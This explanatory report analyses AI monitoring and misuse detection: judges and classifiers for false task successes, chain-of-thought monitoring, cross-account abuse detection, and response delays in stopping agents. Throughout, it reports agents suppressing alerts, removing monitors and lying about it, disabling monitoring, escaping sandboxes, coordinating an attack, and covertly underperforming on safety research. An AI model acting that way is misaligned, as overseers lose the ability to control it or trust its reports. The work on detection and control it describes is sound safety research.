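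Advani compared two ways of finding these sessions. The first was a small statistical classifier that learns which short word patterns are typical of false successes. The second was a judge, a general language model that reads the session and decides whether the agent completed the task. Each method scored the sessions, and Advani calculated what would happen if a company sent the most suspicious 10% to human reviewers. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

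| With 10% of sessions flagged | Small classifier | Strongest judge, as reported | Strongest judge, same mix as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes caught | 72% | 13% | about 16% |
| Precision | 50% | 58% | about 11% |

The reported figures are not directly comparable because the classifier and the judge were tested on different mixes of sessions. The figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's sessions were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. In the judge's set, even a perfect detector that flagged 10% of sessions could have caught only 22% of the false successes. If the judge had the same error rates on the classifier's mix, it would catch a slightly larger share of false successes, but only about 11% of the sessions it flagged would be false successes. The classifier would still catch a larger share than the judge, and the judge would lose its apparent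 advantage in precision. These estimates are rough because the judge's reported result rests on about 19 flagged sessions.

The 72% catch rate is probably too high for new tasks. Advani measured the classifier's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a random false success gets a more suspicious score than a random real success, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.94 when its training data could include other attempts at the same tasks, but about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, 0.94 corresponds to a catch rate of about 72% at this flag rate, and 0.83 to about 45%. No judge scored above 0.64 with any of the instructions Advani tried.

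The judges apparently did badly because they relied on confident language. They rated sessions with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database. Giving them the exact task requirements made almost no difference. Advani found a similar weakness on a second benchmark, where the judges received only a list of the agent's calls. They tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

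The small classifier takes about a millisecond per session, while a judge takes about four seconds. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of the job it was trained on. When trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it reached an AUROC of only about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field, it reached 0.79–0.83. Both methods were also sensitive to style. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in the language of success, roughly 20–25% of the verdicts changed.

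The judges in the study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much older than the models OpenAI now uses as monitors, so a current judge may well do better. But any monitor that reads only the conversation has to infer whether the refund exists, while a program can look it up in the database. In one part of the benchmark, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, and false success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% or more in the other two parts. That part also differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Layer 3 of OpenAI's system makes a similar check for security by comparing session records with network logs.

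### Whether to rely on the chain of thought

One reason to rely on the chain of thought is that models write it to help solve problems, so an agent planning something complicated usually has to work it out in text that a monitor can read. Models have also been bad at deliberately controlling that text. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on tests that gave models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Another model noticed that it had used a forbidden word and then used it four more times.

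The results ranged from 0.1% for one model to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both made it harder for models to control their written reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring agents on long tasks. But a model might still be able to hide a plan, because leaving out an incriminating thought could be easier than obeying an arbitrary rule about vocabulary.

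If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, and OpenAI has observed this in experiments. The company therefore keeps examples flagged by a monitor in the training data and leaves their reward unchanged. It gives up a direct way to discourage misconduct in order to keep it visible.

The policy is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had judged the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed after reviewing the evidence. To help developers track such changes, OpenAI has published a set of tests with its own measure of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning. The measure multiplies the catch rate by the share of harmless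 cases that the monitor doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Honest reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success. It argued at length in its reasoning that its actions should have worked but never checked whether they had, so a monitor searching that reasoning for deceit would have found none.

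OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI responds that monitoring is one layer among several, that training models to behave well is the main protection, and that it needs ways to examine models that don't depend on their reasoning. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may well reflect better behaviour, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could also raise fewer flags because the reasoning reveals less, even if behaviour hasn't improved.

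Some critics think OpenAI relies too heavily on monitors. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for withdrawing its long-running model but argued that catching a model's constant escape attempts is not a medium- or long-term solution. He thinks developers should use such incidents to find the underlying problem instead of patching each one. OpenAI partly did this with its extra training on remembering instructions, but that addressed only one cause.

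The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases from October in which agents doing internal coding work weakened the monitoring itself. OpenAI placed neither case in its most severe category. One agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include automatic security alerts, and suppressed them. An Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code and later claimed that it hadn't. OpenAI says both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed them to weaken the safeguards. The company is making its monitors harder for agents to disable and testing whether its models look for excuses to avoid oversight.

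## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

A session monitor examines one session at a time, so a person can hide misuse by dividing the work until no single session looks bad. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian operator who developed spying software through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. To catch someone like this, a provider has to connect activity across sessions and accounts.

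### From a flag to a ban

Detection starts with signals too weak to act on, such as a classifier's flag on one exchange. Language models summarise conversations, and software groups similar ones to reveal patterns across many accounts. Investigators then examine the accounts behind a suspicious group and look for evidence elsewhere, such as public posts. If they conclude that someone is misusing the model, the provider can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. Anthropic's systems can also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

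The formula for combining the steps of a session also works for the requests from an account. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and misusers are twice as likely as ordinary users to send a certain kind of request. If the requests are independent, the probability of misuse rises with each such request as follows.

| Requests of this kind | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
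| 1 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 99 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 57% |

One suspicious request is very weak evidence of misuse. Ten raise the probability of misuse about a thousandfold, but 98 of every 99 users who make ten are still innocent. That justifies human review, but not a ban. The provider also has to count a user's ordinary requests, each of which slightly lowers the odds of misuse. Otherwise it will end up suspecting its heaviest users, who eventually make ten suspicious requests.

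Requests from one person are rarely independent. If a user rewords the same question ten times, the ten requests provide little more evidence than one, so the odds of misuse only double. A person's job or hobby can also lead them to make many related requests. Suppose that for every misuser there are 100 security professionals who each make these requests just as often. A long series of requests then rules out nearly everyone else but can't separate the misuser from the professionals, so the probability of misuse never rises above about 1%, even after 17 requests or 100. To tell them apart, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as signs that the user has no permission to test the systems in question.

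### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. A Claude model briefly describes each conversation, for example by the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into groups. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to much more specific topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

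Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the company discovered a network of automated accounts using similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* quotes the reasoning that generating keywords for your own blog is fine, but doing it from masses of free accounts is abuse. Anthropic removed the network.

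Clio can also expose errors in classifiers. It found harmful conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had missed because the user had asked for a translation. It also found harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged, including job seekers' questions about their own résumés and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Clio's ratings and the classifiers' had a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations, but this doesn't measure accuracy, since both systems could miss the same harmful conversations.

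Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how much misuse Clio detects. If a user successfully disguises the purpose of a conversation, Clio may well identify the apparent topic correctly and miss the misuse.

Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. The standard version discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, so it could miss a lone operator with an unusual project. For safety work, Anthropic uses a version that can link results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, only a small number of authorised staff can view those results. When Anthropic announced Clio, it said it did not use the output to penalise accounts automatically.

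Even summaries can reveal private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that Clio produced from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that free-text summaries make formal privacy guarantees difficult. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

### Scoring accounts

By March 2025, Anthropic's investigators were combining Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls the investigators' work a safety net for harms that the company's standard detection misses.

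Anthropic has since added a risk score for accounts involved in cyberattacks, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. An account can get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. They scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

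The number of different attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The median account used 16. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for how it chained the techniques together, so a detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it too low. However, they scored accounts that Anthropic had already banned and based the scores partly on investigators' findings, so the study doesn't show how well the score would pick out such a group among millions of ordinary users.

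### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation by GTG-1002, a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had divided its work into parts that each looked legitimate, so checking them one by one revealed little. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't say which system flagged the activity or what threshold was crossed. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Anthropic cites this rate as proof of automation, and it may also have contributed to the detection.

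The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. They found that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

A handful of the intrusions had succeeded, and the group had taken data from victims' systems. There was also evidence that it had handed its access to other teams. If so, banning its accounts would not have removed the intruders from the victims' networks.

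Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. It also doesn't say how many intrusions came before it detected the campaign and how many came during the ten days that followed, when some accounts may still have been active. It concedes that the group avoided detection for long enough to launch its campaign. Afterwards the company improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

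### Evidence from outside the platform

Investigators can learn a lot by comparing what a user writes with activity outside the platform. In a case OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but that the user also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's investigators then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The status reports revealed more about the operation than the refused request did, even though a request to edit such a report looks harmless.

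Public posts also helped OpenAI link accounts to each other. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were used to write comments and make images for fake accounts on X. OpenAI connected one cluster to a wider network on X partly because accounts from both had quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. New accounts usually have few followers, so these two signs are not independent, but the timing of the quotes adds some evidence. X also appears to have suspended all of these accounts without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI banned both clusters, whose posts had attracted little attention.

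Outsiders sometimes find an operation before the provider does. Anthropic identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a group in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. The providers' own monitoring had apparently not prompted either investigation.

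### Why bans don't give a catch rate

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many networks it missed. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study are even less suitable for estimating this rate, because Guru and colleagues chose only the banned accounts that had enough detail to analyse.

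Trends in bans are also hard to interpret. If a provider bans twice as many accounts as the year before, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved. In Anthropic's study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to more dangerous use of Claude but accept that better detection may have contributed.

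Independent confirmation, such as the suspensions by X, makes it more likely that the providers' cases are real, but it is little help in estimating how much they miss. Outside tips are more useful for that. If outsiders find 20 operations on their own and the provider has already caught 12 of them, its catch rate is about 60%. As with the employees' reports at OpenAI, this estimate is fair only if the cases are typical. For anyone to calculate it, providers would have to publish the tips about accounts they had already banned as well as the tips that opened new cases.

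### When the provider keeps no record

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, so the provider does not store their prompts and answers. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators have no history to read afterwards. Anthropic also excludes certain accounts from Clio's safety runs, including those of trusted organisations with such agreements.

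In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content. If the grant request had also gone through that service, Anthropic might have had much less to investigate.

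Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users still reached Claude through partners that retained no data.

A provider could compromise by keeping flags and their dates but not the text. That would be enough to add up suspicion over time, but without the text, investigators would struggle to tell whether ten flags came from ten separate attempts at misuse or from one innocent project.

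### Work spread over accounts and companies

If a misuser splits the ten requests in the earlier example evenly among five accounts that the provider can't link, each account's probability of misuse is 1 in 25,000 instead of 1 in 99, because each makes only two requests.

Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is unremarkable. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now uses metadata to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against many at once. Linking accounts this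 way risks implicating innocent people, who may share a network connection with a misuser.

Stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, create the opposite problem by mixing the thief's activity with the owner's in one account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one customer's key for roughly three weeks, and a political hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. The owner's normal use partly hides the attack, and banning the account also cuts off the owner.

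Other operations spread their work over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play invented people, while other companies' models produced pictures and suggested replies. Claude sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers, but this kind of sharing helps only after someone has recognised the operation. Combining weak signals from several companies earlier might catch more operations, but it would mean sharing information about many innocent users.

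### Verified access

A provider can also ask users who they are instead of inferring it from their requests. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited work such as developing ransomware. For riskier tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using the models. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's advanced cyber features takes a similar approach.

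Verification helps most when a provider can't tell misusers from professionals by their requests alone. In the earlier example, with 100 professionals for every misuser, suppose the check admits 80% of the professionals and 10% of the misusers. The share of misusers among those admitted then falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. Verification should also make bans last longer, because a banned user can't register again under the same name.

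In this example, 20 of the 100 professionals lose access, and they may be students, freelancers or researchers who publish under pseudonyms. Those who get access have to provide personal details and wait for approval, and the delay could be harmful for someone responding to an attack. The provider also acquires a list of people who do sensitive security work, which would be valuable to attackers.

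A genuine professional background does not prove good intentions either. Anthropic banned an espionage group, one of whose members had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. One extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' official programmes for reporting security flaws. Verified accounts also attract thieves, so the provider still has to monitor them.

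### Models without a provider

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately. No provider then receives the prompts or has an account to flag, investigate or ban. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its customers, but they can download the same model and run it themselves instead.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. The two clusters it banned in June nevertheless used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. Anthropic found that a Chinese defence researcher was running a private model alongside Claude to develop software for attacking air defences. A provider that bans such a user can no longer see the project, which may continue. Detection then depends on a social network, a security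 team or the police noticing what the operation does in public or to its victims.

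## From an alert to a stopped agent

Investigators can spend days deciding whether to ban an account. An agent that is already doing damage leaves much less time, because it keeps working until something stops it. A monitor has to detect the activity, an alert has to reach somebody who can act, that person has to decide what to do, and then the agent has to stop. The delays add up:

total delay = detection + notification + decision + shutdown

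Suppose an agent makes one tool call every five seconds, or 12 a minute.

| Delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 36 | 3,600 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 36,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 | 180,000 |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, since one call can send out a password while a thousand others just read files. Even a three-minute response, which is fast for people, comes too late to prevent the first harmful action, which only a limit or a blocking monitor can do. A quick response still helps when the harm takes many steps, as most break-ins do, because it can stop the agent before the worst step.

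Speeding up the slowest stage usually prevents the most calls. If an agent makes 12 calls a minute, and detection takes 12 minutes and everything after it takes 150, halving the detection time prevents 72 calls, while halving the rest prevents 900.

### The run of 20 September 2026

These delays are close to the real ones in a training run at OpenAI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. OpenAI had meant to block the training environment's internet access, but the agent found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report by DonanımHaber, gives the times from OpenAI's timeline. The last column of the table uses the invented rate of 12 calls a minute.

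| Event | Time | Since previous event | Calls at 12 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets its first outside reply | 09:50 | | |
| Monitor raises a top-priority alert | 10:02 | 12 minutes | 144 |
| Reviewer acknowledges the alert | 10:05 | 3 minutes | 36 |
| Staff stop the run by hand | 12:34 | 2 hours 29 minutes | 1,788 |

The real agent did far less than the last column implies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports at least 20 queries to the chatbot, including one about the capital of France. Most of the others concerned the agent's task of identifying the author of a blog post, which it failed to do.

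Romanian outlet Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* and NDTV Profit both put the alert at about 15 minutes. The discrepancy hardly matters, because about nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it, and a reviewer who believes the run will stop by itself has little reason to check. An automatic stop that fails silently can therefore cause a longer delay than no automatic stop. 20 September was also a Sunday, which may have mattered.

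Monitoring systems can cover different environments, so one may raise an alert in an environment that another reportedly excluded. But if only that second system can halt a run, the alert notifies people without stopping the run.

OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitor had underrated the severity of some of them. According to Mediafax, some assessments assumed that an agent had not got out because it failed to get the information it was looking for, although its requests had already left the environment. A severity rating should depend on whether a request left, since a request can carry data out even if the reply is useless.

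OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, each of which should prevent the same kind of access on its own. It also restricted traffic to a short allowlist and revised its alert-response procedures. It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack in July had not been enough.

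### Making a failed control stop the agent

Many systems let an agent run until it receives a command to stop. If the monitor crashes, the command gets lost or the stopping program has a bug, the agent keeps running. Engineers call this failing open. A system that fails closed lets the agent continue only while its controls are working.

One way to build this is with permits that expire. Suppose that every 20 seconds the monitor checks that it is receiving the agent's activity and, if it is, issues a permit that lasts 60 seconds. The harness runs tool calls only while it has a valid permit. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, the agent can make at most about 12 more calls. A reviewer can also stop the agent by blocking renewal, even if the reviewer's message never reaches the harness. The harness has to run outside the sandbox, because an agent that could change the harness might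 remove the permit check.

Failing closed causes unnecessary stops. If the monitor is unavailable for two minutes once a day, every agent that depends on it stops once a day. A training run can usually restart from a saved copy, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The harness should stop the agent between calls where it can, and save the session so a person can resume it.

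An automatic stop also needs a fast manual backup. If the automatic stop works with probability *p* and takes one minute, and a manual stop takes two and a half hours, then after an alert the agent makes on average:

calls = *p* × 12 + (1 − *p*) × 1,800

With *p* at 90%, the average is about 191 calls, of which 180 come from the one case in ten where the automatic stop fails. Raising *p* to 99% cuts the average to about 30. Keeping *p* at 90% but cutting the manual stop to 30 minutes lowers it to about 47. Making the automatic stop instant would save only 11 calls, so a company gains much more from checking that the stop works than from making it faster.

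Stopping an agent also requires stopping everything it has started. Halting the harness prevents new tool calls, but a command already running in the sandbox continues until somebody ends it. Programs on other machines, scheduled jobs and other agents may keep running, and a copied credential works until its owner revokes it. Responders should cut off network access and revoke credentials first, then end the processes, and keep the session record so that they can find whatever is left.

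Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases, found by OpenAI, in which one of its agents launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitors still covered the agent but not the new deployment. OpenAI has instructed auto-review, its check on requests to leave the Codex sandbox, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. Such a workload would be stopped without anyone having to detect misbehaviour first.

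### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

A person who is unsure about an alert may leave the agent running while they investigate. For serious alerts, OpenAI's August policy reversed that default and made pausing the agent the expected response when doubt remains.

The time limit is usually given as 30 minutes, but OpenAI has used that figure for several different things. In March, according to AiNews, it was the time for rating a session after it ended. CyberScoop reports that after the July breach, OpenAI promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, which is a limit on detection and notification. If staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, an agent can work for an hour and make 720 calls before the rule stops it.

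On 20 September the monitor raised its alert at 10:02, so a 30-minute limit on the decision would have expired at 10:32. Stopping the run then would have ended it about two hours earlier and prevented 1,464 calls at the invented rate. The limit could have had this effect only if a working stop, automatic or manual, had ended the run when the time expired.

The rule also relies on alerts being fairly precise. Suppose one reviewer is on duty and clearing a false alarm takes ten minutes. The reviewer can clear three alarms in half an hour, so if ten arrive at once, seven processes stop before anyone examines them. To avoid this, the reviewer may start clearing alarms after a glance, much as Claude Code's users came to approve permission prompts. A company that adopts the rule needs enough reviewers for the busiest half-hour, or a second automated stage that removes most of the false alarms first.

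### Who can stop an agent

The person who receives an alert isn't always allowed to act on it. In March, OpenAI's internal monitor alerted its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. The August policy added the research teams, who know most about their own runs but lose the most work when one stops. A sensible rule would let anyone on duty stop a process but require someone who doesn't depend on the results to approve its restart. Restarting needs the stricter check because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while a mistaken stop usually only delays the work.

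An alert's severity rating determines how quickly someone is called to respond. At OpenAI, only alerts with the highest rating, P0, page the security team immediately. The alert on 20 September was rated P0 and reached a person within three minutes. The two cases from October in which agents weakened their own monitoring got lower ratings, and neither run stopped automatically. Rating an alert too low can therefore delay a decision by hours. Inc. Russia reports that after the July breach OpenAI introduced round-the-clock response and more ways to stop dangerous tasks.

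Stan describes a bill from U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. A bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the kill switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September directing officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

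A government order could help if a company refused to stop, but it would probably arrive too late for an incident that unfolds in minutes. The problem on 20 September was that the stop didn't work, not that anyone lacked the authority to act. The regular checks in California's order address that failure more directly. Experts quoted by Bloomberg also doubt that one switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. Their objection applies to shutting down a model everywhere, which is much harder than ending one training run.

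### What monitoring missed in July

Detection was the main delay in the Hugging Face breach. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six days, too late to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

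METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. If each agent made one call every five seconds, an invented rate, 700 agents would make 8,400 calls a minute, so responders couldn't have dealt with the agents one by one. They would have needed to stop the whole group with a single action and shut down the message board, because a new agent could have picked up the old instructions there. Only someone who compared sessions would have seen the scale of the coordination.

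OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on others. Better detection would help with the missed signs, but OpenAI also needed a rule that obliged somebody to decide whether to intervene when it did see one.

When OpenAI later replayed the incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. Even if staff had taken as long to stop the agents as they did in September, they would have done so more than a day before the breach. However, the replay tested only detection.

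In response, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring the chain of thought so that the company can intervene sooner. The limits matter most in another incident like this because they don't depend on anyone responding quickly.

### Incidents found weeks or months later

Companies discover some incidents only when they search their old records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation and opened public and private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data, and that the portal does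 not handle medical records or payments to individuals.

OpenAI told the government about the visit 84 days after it happened. Until then, the government had no warning from the company to close the gap or check whether anyone else had used it. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would also have lost its record of the visit. Response plans usually focus on the company's own systems, but they also need a deadline for telling affected outsiders.

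OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got around security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expects the review to last several months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Independent investigators have also found agent activity before OpenAI announced it. Six of them identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

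Anthropic has had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that they came from misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The public learned of the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened. The disclosure date gives only an upper limit on detection time, because a company may spend weeks investigating before it publishes.

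The behaviour disclosed in November did little or no visible damage. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but it isn't sure. Because the scripts had to run before they could do harm, a monitor that checked files as the agent wrote them would have had time to intervene.

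Earlier that month, OpenAI reported that Astra had worked less effectively on safety research than on comparable tasks. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed the problem themselves, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment in most of the affected sessions. A faster response would not have helped in those sessions, because there was no alert to respond to.

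The total number of incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the July attack and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

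Outside assessors may be able to settle some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo Research will get records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. Those records could show how long OpenAI takes to respond in ordinary cases as well as the ones it chooses to publish. But Inc. Russia notes that Apollo can study only models and periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

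### The UK government's tests

AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Scientific American reports that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. UK AISI considers the lack of explicit instructions a possible contributing cause. Unclear instructions also slow the response, because a reviewer has to work out whether the agent has broken a rule before deciding whether to stop it.

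Evaluators often switch off the companies' production classifiers, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of Astra, so these runs shouldn't be taken as a test of those classifiers.

### Agents in customers' hands

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI happened in training, testing or internal work, under different conditions from those of a commercial product. Developers may remove safeguards, set nearly impossible tasks or run models they never intend to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the July attack was an internal research prototype. The number of such incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent will do something similar. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in that attack, so these incidents aren't completely separate from commercial products.

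Delay is calculated the same way in both settings, but the person who has to respond is often different. A developer can end its own training run. In a product, the customer usually owns the files and credentials and may be the only person who knows whether an action was intended. That is a good reason for OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents to leave the decision to the user.

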